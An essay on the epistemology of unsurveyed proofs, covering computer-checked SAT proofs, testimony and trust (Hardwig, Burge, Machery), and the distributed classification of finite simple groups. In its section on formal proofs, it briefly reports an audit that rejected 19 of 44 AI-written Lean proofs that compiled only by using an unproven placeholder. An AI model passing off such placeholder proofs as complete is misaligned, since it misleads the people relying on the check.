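# Rational trust in results no human has checked end to end

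## Results that no one person has checked

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², and that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A computer wrote the proof of impossibility, which takes up almost 200 terabytes, and no person has read it.

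According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), the mathematician Ronald Graham accepted this solution and paid the $100 he had offered for one. What makes it rational for a community to treat a result as settled, and to build on it, when none of its members can vouch for the whole argument? Graham himself asked, in a remark that appears in *Passages of Proof*, whether a proof that no human can hope to check is really a proof.

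### What a proof is for

A proof is an argument whose steps make it impossible for its stated assumptions to be true and its conclusion false. The most basic assumptions are called axioms, and a conclusion that has a proof is called a theorem. Mathematicians want a proof to show that the theorem is true and, ideally, to explain why. They also expect its author to write it so that others can check it for mistakes.

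An argument can prove even a simple claim without explaining why it is true. *Explanation* (2023) gives the example that no whole number up to 42 has 1,800 as its square. One can prove this by squaring every number from 0 to 42 and seeing that none gives 1,800, or by noticing that 42² is only 1,764 and that smaller numbers have smaller squares. Both arguments are conclusive, but only the second shows why the claim is true.

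The triples proof is almost entirely a list of that kind. Heule and colleagues call the output of such programs "a giant heap of random information", though they found one legible piece in theirs. In every successful sorting of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², 7,825 cannot go in either group. Anyone with a calculator can follow that last step, but nobody can read the part that shows why those four numbers are always grouped this way.

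How much the missing explanation matters is in dispute. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the geometer William Thurston on the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof relied on a huge computation and caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt and arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that a proof no human can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. They may well be right about what makes a proof valuable, but a mathematician who needs a theorem as one step in another argument needs it to be true, and can use it without knowing why it holds.

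Reliance depends more on whether others can check the argument. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whom Weatherall and Wolfson also cite, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced just by considering each of the steps. This assumes that an expert can get through the steps. A proof is *surveyable* if it is short and clear enough for one competent person to do an *end-to-end check*, which means following every step from the assumptions to the conclusion. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces the term "surveyable" to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who meant a proof that people can recognise and reproduce as the same proof, whatever its length. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko used the term to argue against the four-colour proof.

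### Four conditions that people run together

Someone who objects that "nobody has really checked this" may mean any of four things.

In the simplest case, nobody has checked the whole result yet, though a willing reader still could. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to go through the proof and vouch for it, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so.

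The problem is much worse when nobody could check the whole proof. Reading the triples proof would take an estimated 10 billion years (*Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read*, 2016), so recruiting volunteers won't help. But the theorem may have another proof that people could read. Heule and colleagues leave that question open.

Another complaint is that nobody understands the triples proof. A careful student can confirm each line of a proof and still have no idea what makes it work. Understanding also doesn't require a complete check, and the method behind the triples proof is easy to grasp. Each number gets a yes-or-no variable for which group it is in, and each triple becomes a constraint on three variables. One program then splits the problem into a million cases, and another derives a contradiction in every case. A reader can understand all of that and still not know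 why the theorem is true.

Finally, nobody may be able to inspect how the result was produced, a condition that philosophers call *epistemic opacity*. Tao finds current AI tools "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially those whose workings are a company secret. But an opaque process can still produce a result that is easy to check. A computer can check a successful sorting of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second, and the sorting is equally good however it was found. Opacity does harm when people cannot test the result itself and have to trust its source.

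### How a result comes to be unsurveyed

The oldest way to produce a result that no one person has checked is to divide the work among many authors. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, the structures with which mathematicians describe symmetry. *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* (2019) puts its proof at over 10,000 pages across many dozens of articles. Mathematicians have worked since 1985 on a simpler version, which may still run to 5,000 pages. The one-brain barrier is the limit on what one person has the time and memory to learn. Presumably each page of the original proof had an author who understood it, but no single reader has followed them all.

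With a long calculation, nobody has even that local understanding. People design the program and know what kind of step it takes, but nobody works through the steps. The triples proof soon lost its size record to Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017), which settled a related question, about sums instead of squares, with a proof of more than two petabytes, about ten times as large.

An AI system can supply the idea for a proof as well as the labour. In 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the flow to a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on what remains for human mathematicians to do, acknowledges that one can have every reason to trust the certificate for such a proof and still lack an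 illuminating account of what happens in the fluid. More such proofs will probably come, and they may be hard to read. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper with a section on machine-generated proofs, expects them to appear first on problems that require many techniques at once and a great deal of detail, where human readers tire soonest.

One result can involve all three routes. An AI system can write a proof that contains an enormous calculation and depends on theorems that took a hundred earlier papers to establish.

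### Formal proofs

The Navier–Stokes announcement came with a version of the proof that a computer can check, and without one it would not be reasonable to take such an announcement seriously. Proofs in journals are informal. They mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps to the reader. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a fixed logical language. People write and check formal proofs in software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle.

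DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, give a small example in Lean of the ancient theorem that the prime numbers never run out. For any number n, the theorem promises

`∃ p, Prime p ∧ p ≥ n`

or in words, "there is a p such that p is prime and p is at least n". The proof underneath starts by defining m as n! + 1, which is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, plus one. It then proceeds by steps as small as showing that m is at least 2. The *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether each step is valid, has to accept all of them. Its designers keep it small so that people can audit it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) draws the moral for proofs written by AI: nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker.

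Philosophers still debate how formal proofs relate to informal ones. On the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Few people ever do that work, and Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues worry in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that this gap between the theory and practice of proof endangers the standing of mathematics as an exact science. *What is a proof?* (2019) recommends having both kinds whenever feasible, since people write informal proofs for one another and formal proofs are mostly for machines.

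### Knowledge, acceptance and error

A mathematician who has checked a proof end to end knows the theorem from the argument itself. A community *accepts* a theorem when its members cite it and build on it without asking for further proof, which they can do even if none of them has checked the proof end to end. Whether the community as a whole then *knows* the theorem is a separate question, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, use the classification of finite simple groups as their test case for it. Tao uses "acceptance" more strictly, to mean that other mathematicians have digested the result and worked it into their own research. That is slow, whereas acceptance in the sense used here can follow within days of a computer check.

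Accepting a proof can be reasonable and still turn out to be a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem. Readers went over it carefully, but they all missed an error that Percy Heawood found eleven years later. The theorem is true, so they had accepted a bad proof but not a false result.

An example from DeDeo and Duede shows how a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion. Suppose there were a largest prime, N, and let M be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, but M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. There is indeed no largest prime, but the argument is wrong to infer that M is prime just because no number from 2 to N divides it. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. The argument can be repaired by noting that M must have *some* prime factor, which has to be larger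 than N. Slips of this size are common in print, and Weatherall and Wolfson note that even defenders of the Standard View admit this.

Finding a gap in a proof removes a reason to believe the theorem but gives no reason to think it false. Likewise, confirming a theorem does not vindicate every argument for it. For example, a Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes does not repair a faulty argument for the same theorem. Someone who only cites the theorem can ignore the fault, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method.

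Error can enter in the reasoning, in the checking, or in the reading of what was proved, and the three are easy to tell apart in the triples proof. The reasoning would be wrong if a bug had made the solving program declare one of the million cases impossible when it was not. Heule and colleagues guarded against this by running a separate checking program over the output, which took about 16,000 processor hours. The checking program could also have a bug, so *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, in which a different solver rebuilt the proof and a formally verified checker checked it. This confirmed the result, "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct".

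That proviso concerns whether the formula correctly represents the problem. The solver worked only on a long logical formula, which contains no squares or sums. For each triple, the formula requires at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group and at least one in the second. If the encoding program had added a constraint for three numbers that are not a Pythagorean triple, the solver might have produced a flawless proof about a different problem. Rechecking the proof would not have revealed the error. The risk here is slight because the encoding program is 19 lines long and people can read it.

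Proof assistants have the same weak points. One is a lapse in checking. Lean allows a placeholder that tells it to assume a result without proof, so a file can compile, meaning that Lean processes it without reporting an error, and still not contain a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an audit that threw out 19 of 44 compiled AI-written proofs for this reason. Misreading is harder to catch. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about pairs of primes, in Isabelle. Every step was valid, but no number met the definition of "prime" that it used, so the theorem did not apply to any numbers.

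People can also misreport a theorem even when the definitions in it are sound. The Navier–Stokes result announced by OpenAI concerns a fluid under an outside force. Anyone who leaves out the force when describing the result is claiming that the computer checked a stronger theorem than it did.

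## Relying on what other people know

Nearly everyone who repeats the Navier–Stokes result has neither read the proof nor run the checker. They rely on *testimony*, which is someone's spoken or written word taken as a reason to believe something. The people who told them may well be relying on testimony too. People acquire most of their scientific beliefs this way, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in two papers that scientists and mathematicians cannot avoid it either.

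### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) admits he believes relativity is correct, although after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" he doubts he could ever follow the evidence for it. He argues that such beliefs can be rational, using the case of an expert, A, a layman, B, and a claim, p.

1. A has evidence for p, because A has carried out the inquiry that it takes to get it.
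2. B has not carried out that inquiry. B may also lack the training to do so, to judge A's evidence, or even to understand it.
3. B does have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons concern A's training and work, and not p itself.
4. B's belief in p is rational on that basis. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society found out, the less rational its members would become.
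5. B would do worse by working things out alone, because B's inquiry would be cruder than A's. It is therefore sometimes rational not to think for oneself.
6. Experts are in B's position towards other experts, even within their own field, since nobody has time to repeat all the work on which their own depends.
7. So a great deal of expert knowledge has the form "B knows that A knows that p".

Hardwig calls B's situation *epistemic dependence*. B has good reason to believe p only because someone else has the evidence. B can ask a second expert about the first, but then B depends on two people. B may refuse to defer if A seems to be lying, biased or covering for colleagues, and if the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgement where possible. Beyond that, Hardwig offers little help in choosing whom to believe. The point about complex societies shows that deference must often be rational,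 but it can still be foolish in a particular case.

Hardwig's main example of experts who depend on experts is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. It reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures, and one group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that were much of the reason for the work.

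Hardwig reduces such cases to a pattern. A knows one fact, m, and B knows another, n. C knows that A knows m, and also that m implies o. D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p. E knows only that D knows p. If nobody knows all three of m, n and o without relying on someone else's word, does anyone know p? If the facts are lemmas, the pattern could describe a long proof by several authors.

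Hardwig's second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), includes a case from mathematics. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that if a function f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never takes the same value twice inside the unit disc, then no coefficient aₙ has an absolute value greater than n. Louis de Branges of Purdue University proved it in 1984. He had reduced the problem to an inequality about certain polynomials, but he could not prove the inequality himself. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested cases of it by computer and telephoned Richard Askey, who recognised that it followed from a theorem he and George Gasper had published in 1976. De Branges had announced mistaken results before, and few of his American colleagues were eager to read a manuscript of several hundred pages. A seminar in Leningrad worked through the argument with him that spring and confirmed it.

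At first, most mathematicians had only the seminar's word that the proof was correct. But they were better placed than the physicists, because the published proof of the Bieberbach conjecture is sixteen pages long and a specialist can read it, while nobody can redo the charm experiment alone. Mathematicians relied on the seminar because it saved them trouble, and any of them could have read the proof instead.

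### Who knows the result?

One can describe the five people in Hardwig's pattern in three ways: nobody knows p, D and E know p without having the evidence, or the group knows p although no member does.

Hardwig concedes that a "courageous enough epistemologist" could say that nobody knows p. Most of modern physics would then not count as knowledge, and people would need a new word for what separates a careful measurement from a guess. Physicists would also still have to decide which of these unknown results to build on.

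If D and E do know p, they know it "vicariously", which is the view Hardwig took in 1991, according to Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. An earlier example of Hardwig's makes this view look strange. An eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, and he confirms that the physicist's credentials are superb, but he has no idea what a quark is. It is doubtful whether he knows that quarks are fundamental particles, since he can repeat the sentence but do almost nothing else with it. Mathematicians are rarely in this position, because someone who borrows a theorem from another field normally has to understand what it says in order to apply it.

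The view that only the group knows something preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. Miller's *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community* defends a more moderate view, that individuals can know things, but sometimes only because other members of their community have the evidence. Miller imagines two people, Jekyll and Hyde, who read a newspaper headline in November 1919 saying that Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations have confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity. Both believe it. Jekyll lives in a world where Eddington did the work properly. Hyde lives in our world, where, on the historical account that Miller follows, Eddington discarded eighteen photographic plates without scientific justification and would otherwise have had to report in favour of Newton. Another historian thinks there was a good reason to exclude the plates, but Miller says that his argument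 does not depend on the details. Jekyll and Hyde have the same reasons for their belief, so if Jekyll knows that the theory is correct and Hyde does not, the difference must lie in the evidence that Eddington's team had.

One could reply that Jekyll does not know either, since he would have believed the headline whatever Eddington had done. Miller answers that scientists overstate their evidence fairly often, so this reply would also imply that people lack knowledge of much that they ordinarily claim to know from experts. Hyde has real counterparts in mathematics, since anyone who believed the four-colour theorem in 1885 because of Kempe's faulty proof had a true belief but did not know the theorem.

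Miller's version seems the most plausible, but it leaves open how closely people must work together before their separate pieces of evidence count as the community's. On either of the last two views, a theorem is only as secure as the work of people its user may never have met.

### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig makes a stronger claim, which most of his critics reject, that B's reasons for believing p are not evidence for p. He argues that the case for p does not get stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and that a chain of people citing one another has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence. He adds in a footnote that if a second expert has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against that expert's, and B's confidence in A adds nothing.

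Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, answers with probabilities. Suppose that evidence for P is anything that makes P more probable for the person who learns it. Let E be the statement that an expert has asserted P, and K the statement that the expert has strong evidence for P. In ordinary cases in mathematics and natural science:

- E makes K more probable: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
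- K makes P more probable: Pr(P | K) > Pr(P).
- For someone who already knows whether K is true, learning E does not make P less probable: Pr(P | E and K) ≥ Pr(P | K), and Pr(P | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(P | not-K).

It follows, by a theorem of Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche, that Pr(P | E) > Pr(P). The expert's word is evidence for P.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an expert has a sound proof of a conjecture, and a 50% chance that the conjecture is true if she does not. The reader should then give the conjecture a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. If the expert announces a proof and the reader becomes 90% confident that it is sound, the probability rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. The reader seems to have learned something that counts in favour of the conjecture.

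Moretti also raises a charge of incoherence, taken from Ben Almassi, who developed it from work by Stella Gaon and Stephen Norris. Hardwig explains why it is rational for B to believe A by saying that B has good reason to think A has evidence. But he also says that experts get much of what they believe from other experts. If testimony is never evidence, then A has no evidence in those cases either, and the explanation fails. Hardwig could reply that B should believe only experts who report their own research. However, laymen often cannot tell whether an expert is doing so, and sometimes the expert obviously is not. For example, students in an introductory physics course are right to believe what they are taught, even though the lecturer did not discover most of it.

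Moretti allows Hardwig one defence, that he meant evidence for the community as a whole. On this reading, when D tells E that p, the five people together have no more evidence than before. Moretti thinks this makes the claim less interesting and does not remove the incoherence. He is probably right about the incoherence, but the weaker claim matters a good deal for unread proofs. A thousand citations may reassure a newcomer that a theorem is true, though perhaps only two people have ever read the proof. Hardwig would lose little by giving up the stronger claim, since he notes that most of his conclusions need only the premise that B's reasons depend on A's.

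### Trust by default

Suppose B knows nothing about a speaker. *Reductionists* think B has no right to believe what the speaker says, because belief in testimony needs independent grounds that ultimately come from perception, memory and experience of how reliable such speakers are. David Hume is the classic example, and *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) connects the view with the Royal Society's motto, *nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". Opponents, from Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century onwards, treat testimony as a basic source of knowledge, like eyesight, that people may trust until they have a reason not to.

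The best-known formulation of this default is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, from *Content Preservation* (1993). It holds that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true, if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend, other things being equal, to present truths. People have this entitlement even if they cannot give this or any other argument for it. Burge later extended the idea to computer proofs.

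Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, thinks that a default right of this kind, even if it existed, would be too weak to support our trust in testimony alone. Miller reports that she compares this trust to a heavy slab and the default right to one of the columns holding it up. A person's background knowledge about speakers and subjects has to supply the other columns. Miller uses the example of *The Truman Show*, whose hero does not realise that everyone around him is an actor. If there is a default right to believe people, Truman has it like anyone else, but most of what he hears is false. So being entitled to believe something may fall well short of knowing it.

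In mathematics the two sides often reach the same conclusion. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) points out that anyone can post a paper claiming to prove a famous conjecture, and that mathematicians are likely to ignore it unless its author is well known. A reductionist would say that they have no grounds for believing the author. Burge could agree that they should not believe the author, because the long record of failed proofs is a strong reason against accepting another. The two sides are more likely to disagree about a routine lemma in a routine paper by a stranger. It seems hard to do without some default trust in that case, though a reductionist can still point to the editor and the referee as positive grounds.

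### Character, and whether science needs trust

By 1991 Hardwig had come to think that knowledge often depends on ethics. For B to rely on A, A has to be honest, careful, and realistic about the limits of what A knows, besides being competent. Honesty, care, and realism are traits of character that B can seldom test.

Self-interest might also make researchers reliable. Miller and Freiman describe a model by Michel Blais in which researchers play a repeated game, rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones, and cooperation is stable. But Karen Frost-Arnold objects that some requests for information happen only once, that some researchers never find out that a colleague has deceived them, and that a graduate student is in no position to retaliate against a professor. Hardwig adds that penalties for fraud are often absent or ineffective. According to the University of Notre Dame's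 *Epistemic Trust*, Hanne Andersen lists several cases of misconduct in which junior scientists apparently fabricated data and their senior colleagues had trusted the wrong person.

The senior colleagues had reason to feel betrayed as well as misled, and many philosophers think the possibility of betrayal separates trust from prediction. Dormandy's *Introduction* (2020) to a collection of essays on trust repeats the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, their clocks would have been wrong, but he would not have betrayed them.

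Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists have to trust one another. He defines trusting a colleague as believing, and acting on the assumption, that the colleague has good reasons for what they report. Scientists can instead *rely* on a colleague, which requires assuming only that the colleague is able to report with good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager plays the best hitters without assuming that they will hit the next ball, since even they fail more often than they succeed. Likewise, a lost hiker may follow directions from someone who sounds unsure, and ask again at the next opportunity. Machery agrees that most scientists do trust their collaborators, but argues that science could continue if they discovered that they should not.

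Machery quotes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had invented his data. She had stopped looking at the original data after his first exciting results. Machery advises someone in her position to keep working with others but to choose them by real signs of competence and good intentions. That is sensible, and reliance may be enough for a laboratory deciding what to try next.

Merely relying on a speaker is a poor basis for a proof. Machery accepts that someone who does so believes only that what the speaker says *might* be true. If a proof borrows ten results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A mathematician who merely relies on those results could publish a theorem that begins "if these ten results hold", but could not honestly state it without that condition. Accepting the theorem outright takes more confidence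 in the borrowed results than reliance provides. Mathematicians have traditionally gained that confidence by publishing the whole argument, so that readers do not have to take the author's word.

### The stricter rule in mathematics

In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no cube is the sum of two cubes, that the same holds for all higher powers, and that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too small to contain. *In the Margins* (Longworth 2015) cites the note as the most famous apparent example of mathematical testimony. Fermat was one of the best mathematicians of his century, and nobody had much reason to think he was lying. Yet mathematicians treated the statement as an open problem until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

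Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, would say that Fermat's readers lacked a transferable proof, one whose steps convince an expert wherever they came from. He contrasts such proofs with the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which checks a large number n by doing a quick calculation with each of several smaller numbers picked at random. A prime passes every time. If n is not prime, it fails with at least three quarters of the smaller numbers, so the chance that it passes with k random choices is at most 1 in 4ᵏ. After fifteen choices that is less than one in a billion, which is probably lower than the chance that a long published proof contains a mistake. But a reader who repeats all fifteen calculations still has to trust that the author picked the numbers at random and did not search for fifteen with which n would pass. Easwaran thinks this is why mathematicians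 will not accept the test as a proof.

Not everyone accepts Easwaran's dividing line. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that such tests are transferable too on any suitable definition, because a sceptical reader can choose fifteen new numbers. Don Fallis, whose earlier work Easwaran was answering, replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability cannot explain why mathematicians reject these arguments completely. Even if Fallis is right, transferability may still be a good ideal.

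Easwaran accepts that mathematicians rely on testimony. An analyst who learns that a side question is equivalent to an axiom known to be independent of standard set theory will stop trying to prove it, without studying the proof of independence. With a very long proof, every mathematician may have to take some parts on trust. But if each part is transferable, there is no single step that everyone has to take on trust. In Hardwig's example, by contrast, only one group of physicists was equipped to make a certain measurement, so all the others had to take it on trust.

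In practice mathematicians often fall short of this ideal. *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (Fallis 2003) examines steps that authors knowingly leave out. Sometimes an author has checked a step and omits it to save space. In what Fallis calls an untraversed gap, the author has never tried to verify directly that each statement in the intended proof follows from earlier ones by basic inferences. The best-known example that Easwaran takes from Fallis is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says roughly that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's argument required that the proof of his first theorem could be carried out inside such a system. He had proved the first theorem only informally, and a full proof of the second appeared years later. Fallis also discusses "folk theorems", which mathematicians use although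 nobody has published a complete and correct proof, and slightly altered versions of standard theorems, which people cite although nobody has verified the alteration.

A proof with such gaps can still be transferable. Easwaran allows any gap as long as relevant experts can see it and still be convinced, and Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, concluded from interviews with mathematicians that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gap. Mistakes are a harder case, because the reader has to correct something the author got wrong. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Others repaired these using his methods, and mathematicians credit him with the proof.

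A proof can also be transferable in principle but too long for a reader to check in practice. Frederick Almgren spent over a decade writing a 1,728-page proof of a theorem on how smooth certain generalised soap films must be. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, said he would feel very fortunate to get through it in a year, and wondered whether the "stellar reputations of the author and editors" were enough for him to cite it. A reader who decides that they are enough is relying on other people's expertise, as Hardwig's layman does, even though the full proof is available.

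### When dependence is rational

Hales's question has no general answer, but to trust the result he would need reason to think that Almgren, or whoever had checked the proof, was competent in this area and honest about what they had done. He would also need reason to think that a serious mistake would probably have been found by now.

An expert's competence has to match the claim we are trusting them on. Easwaran mentions a friend who described one leading logician as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his conjectures kept failing in ways that led to good mathematics. Such a logician may be an excellent guide to what is worth proving but a poor guide to whether a given lemma holds. Outsiders often judge experts by their universities and journals, but Miller and Freiman note that nobody is sure how well prestige tracks reliability. They also describe a field study in which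 scientists questioned collaborators from other disciplines and judged them by how well they explained their work. Questioning people is slower but more informative, since the questions can address the specific claim in doubt.

Honesty includes being clear about how much one has checked. In an interview that Geist and colleagues reproduce, a mathematician imagines having too little time to referee a 50-page paper by a famous colleague, and being tempted to believe that it is correct and to think that "he's publishing it, not I, so it's his responsibility". The referee tells no lies, but readers who took publication to mean that someone had gone through the proof would be wrong.

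When other reasons to trust a result are weak, the chance that a fault would be exposed compensates most for that weakness. Hardwig observes that bad faith matters less among experts than between an expert and a layman, because experts can test one another's arguments and will detect it. This assumes that the argument is open to inspection, that some competent people have a reason to inspect it, and that they would report any fault they found. When all of this holds, the absence of complaints is evidence for the result, but it is no evidence if nobody has looked. In 1984 de Branges had a poor record and a long manuscript, so his word counted for little. It became reasonable to believe him once specialists in Leningrad had spent weeks on the argument without finding a mistake that invalidated it.

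## Proofs divided among many authors

The seminar that confirmed de Branges's proof finished within a few months, but no seminar could do the same for the classification of finite simple groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 Axiom released a complete, computer-checked version of the proof. It also reported that one of the published arguments, from 1986, was wrong.

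### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A cube, for instance, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one and then another has the same effect as a single rotation from the 24, and each has a reverse among them.

Most finite groups break down into smaller ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The twelve rotations that carry the hour marks of a clock face onto one another break down into pieces of size 2, 2 and 3. The five rotations of a regular pentagon do not break down at all, because 5 is prime. Mathematicians call a group of this unbreakable kind *simple*, however large and complicated it is. According to the classification, every finite simple group is one of these:

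- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of the pentagon
- an alternating group, which contains the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
- a group of Lie type, from one of sixteen infinite families built over finite number systems
- one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Finding these groups was hard, but much of the difficulty lay in proving that there are no others. In Plus' *rewriting enormous theorem*, Ronald Solomon, who worked on the proof, compares the list to the periodic table. He says "a lot of us will be somewhat embarrassed" if someone finds a new finite simple group. Chemists can discover a new element without embarrassment because they never claimed to have proved their table complete.

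### How the work was shared out

In 1954 Richard Brauer promoted a strategy for identifying a simple group from the centralisers of its *involutions*. An involution is an element that cancels itself when applied twice, and its centraliser is the smaller group of elements that commute with it, meaning that the order in which the two are applied makes no difference. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group, apart from the cyclic ones, has an even number of elements. Any group with an even number of elements contains an involution, so Brauer's strategy can start on every non-cyclic finite simple group.

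Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step plan for classifying the finite simple groups in 1972, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on Axiom's project. The logic of the proof made it easy to divide among authors. Suppose the list of groups is incomplete, and take the smallest simple group missing from it. Any simple group found inside that one is smaller, so it must already be on the list. Different authors can then handle different cases, depending on what the centralisers look like, without reading each other's work. But the theorem follows only if the cases cover every possibility and each author has proved exactly what the others assume.

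The referee of a single article could hardly check that. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, ran into the problem when they used AI to translate several major parts of the proof into Lean. Their sources often left it unclear which earlier results an argument needed. Two authors may define the same object differently, or use one name for two different objects, and a later author may switch between the versions without saying so. The translated parts may then not fit together, even if each is faithful to its source.

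For a long time, the people involved made up for this. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell base their account on a 2012 history by Alma Steingart, who found that the methods spread largely through teaching and informal conversation. The printed articles abbreviated arguments that specialists had already worked through together. A few people, above all Gorenstein, also had an overview of the whole proof and knew who was responsible for which case.

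This arrangement works only while those people are around. Steingart calls the danger "uninvention", meaning that the articles would still be in the libraries but nobody would know which ones to look for or how to put them together. Partly for this reason, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began rewriting the proof in the 1980s, and Solomon soon joined them. Their version, the second-generation proof, gathers the argument into one series of books.

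Experts other than the authors have read at least some of those books closely. In the errata, last updated in March 2022, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank eighteen people, including Thompson, for finding errors. Some of the errors are tiny, such as a reference to the wrong book by the right author. This is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence about the older articles that the books are meant to replace.

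### The case nobody had finished

When Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, there was still no finished proof for the *quasithin* groups, which are roughly those too small, in a technical sense, for the general methods to work. Gorenstein believed Geoffrey Mason had dealt with them, but Mason's long manuscript was incomplete and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. Koichiro Harada and Solomon later repaired another omission, which concerned a configuration related to one of the sporadic groups.

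The quasithin gap came from an article that did not exist, so rereading each published article would not have exposed it. Only someone who knew the full list of cases and asked to see the proof of each could have noticed it. Most mathematicians were in the position of Hardwig's layman. They relied on Gorenstein, who was relying on a mistaken belief about someone else's work.

In 1983, an outsider could still reasonably accept the theorem on the word of the person best placed to know. Accepting it was less reasonable for a specialist who learned over the following years that the quasithin proof had not appeared. Such a specialist could use the theorem honestly by saying which results depended on it, as many authors did.

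### Who knew the theorem?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three things people might mean by knowing a theorem and its proof. Someone can know that the theorem is correct, perhaps only because a reliable person said so. Someone can know the proof the way people know a city or a programming language, which involves understanding the proof's overall shape and key steps and being able to carry out most of them. Someone can also know the theorem from having worked through the whole proof, as its author or as a careful reader.

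Nobody knew the classification of finite simple groups in the last of these ways. Perhaps a handful of people, such as Gorenstein, Aschbacher, Lyons and Solomon, came close to knowing their way around the whole 15,000-page proof. Everyone else could at best know that the theorem was correct, and only if the people they trusted collectively had good grounds for believing it.

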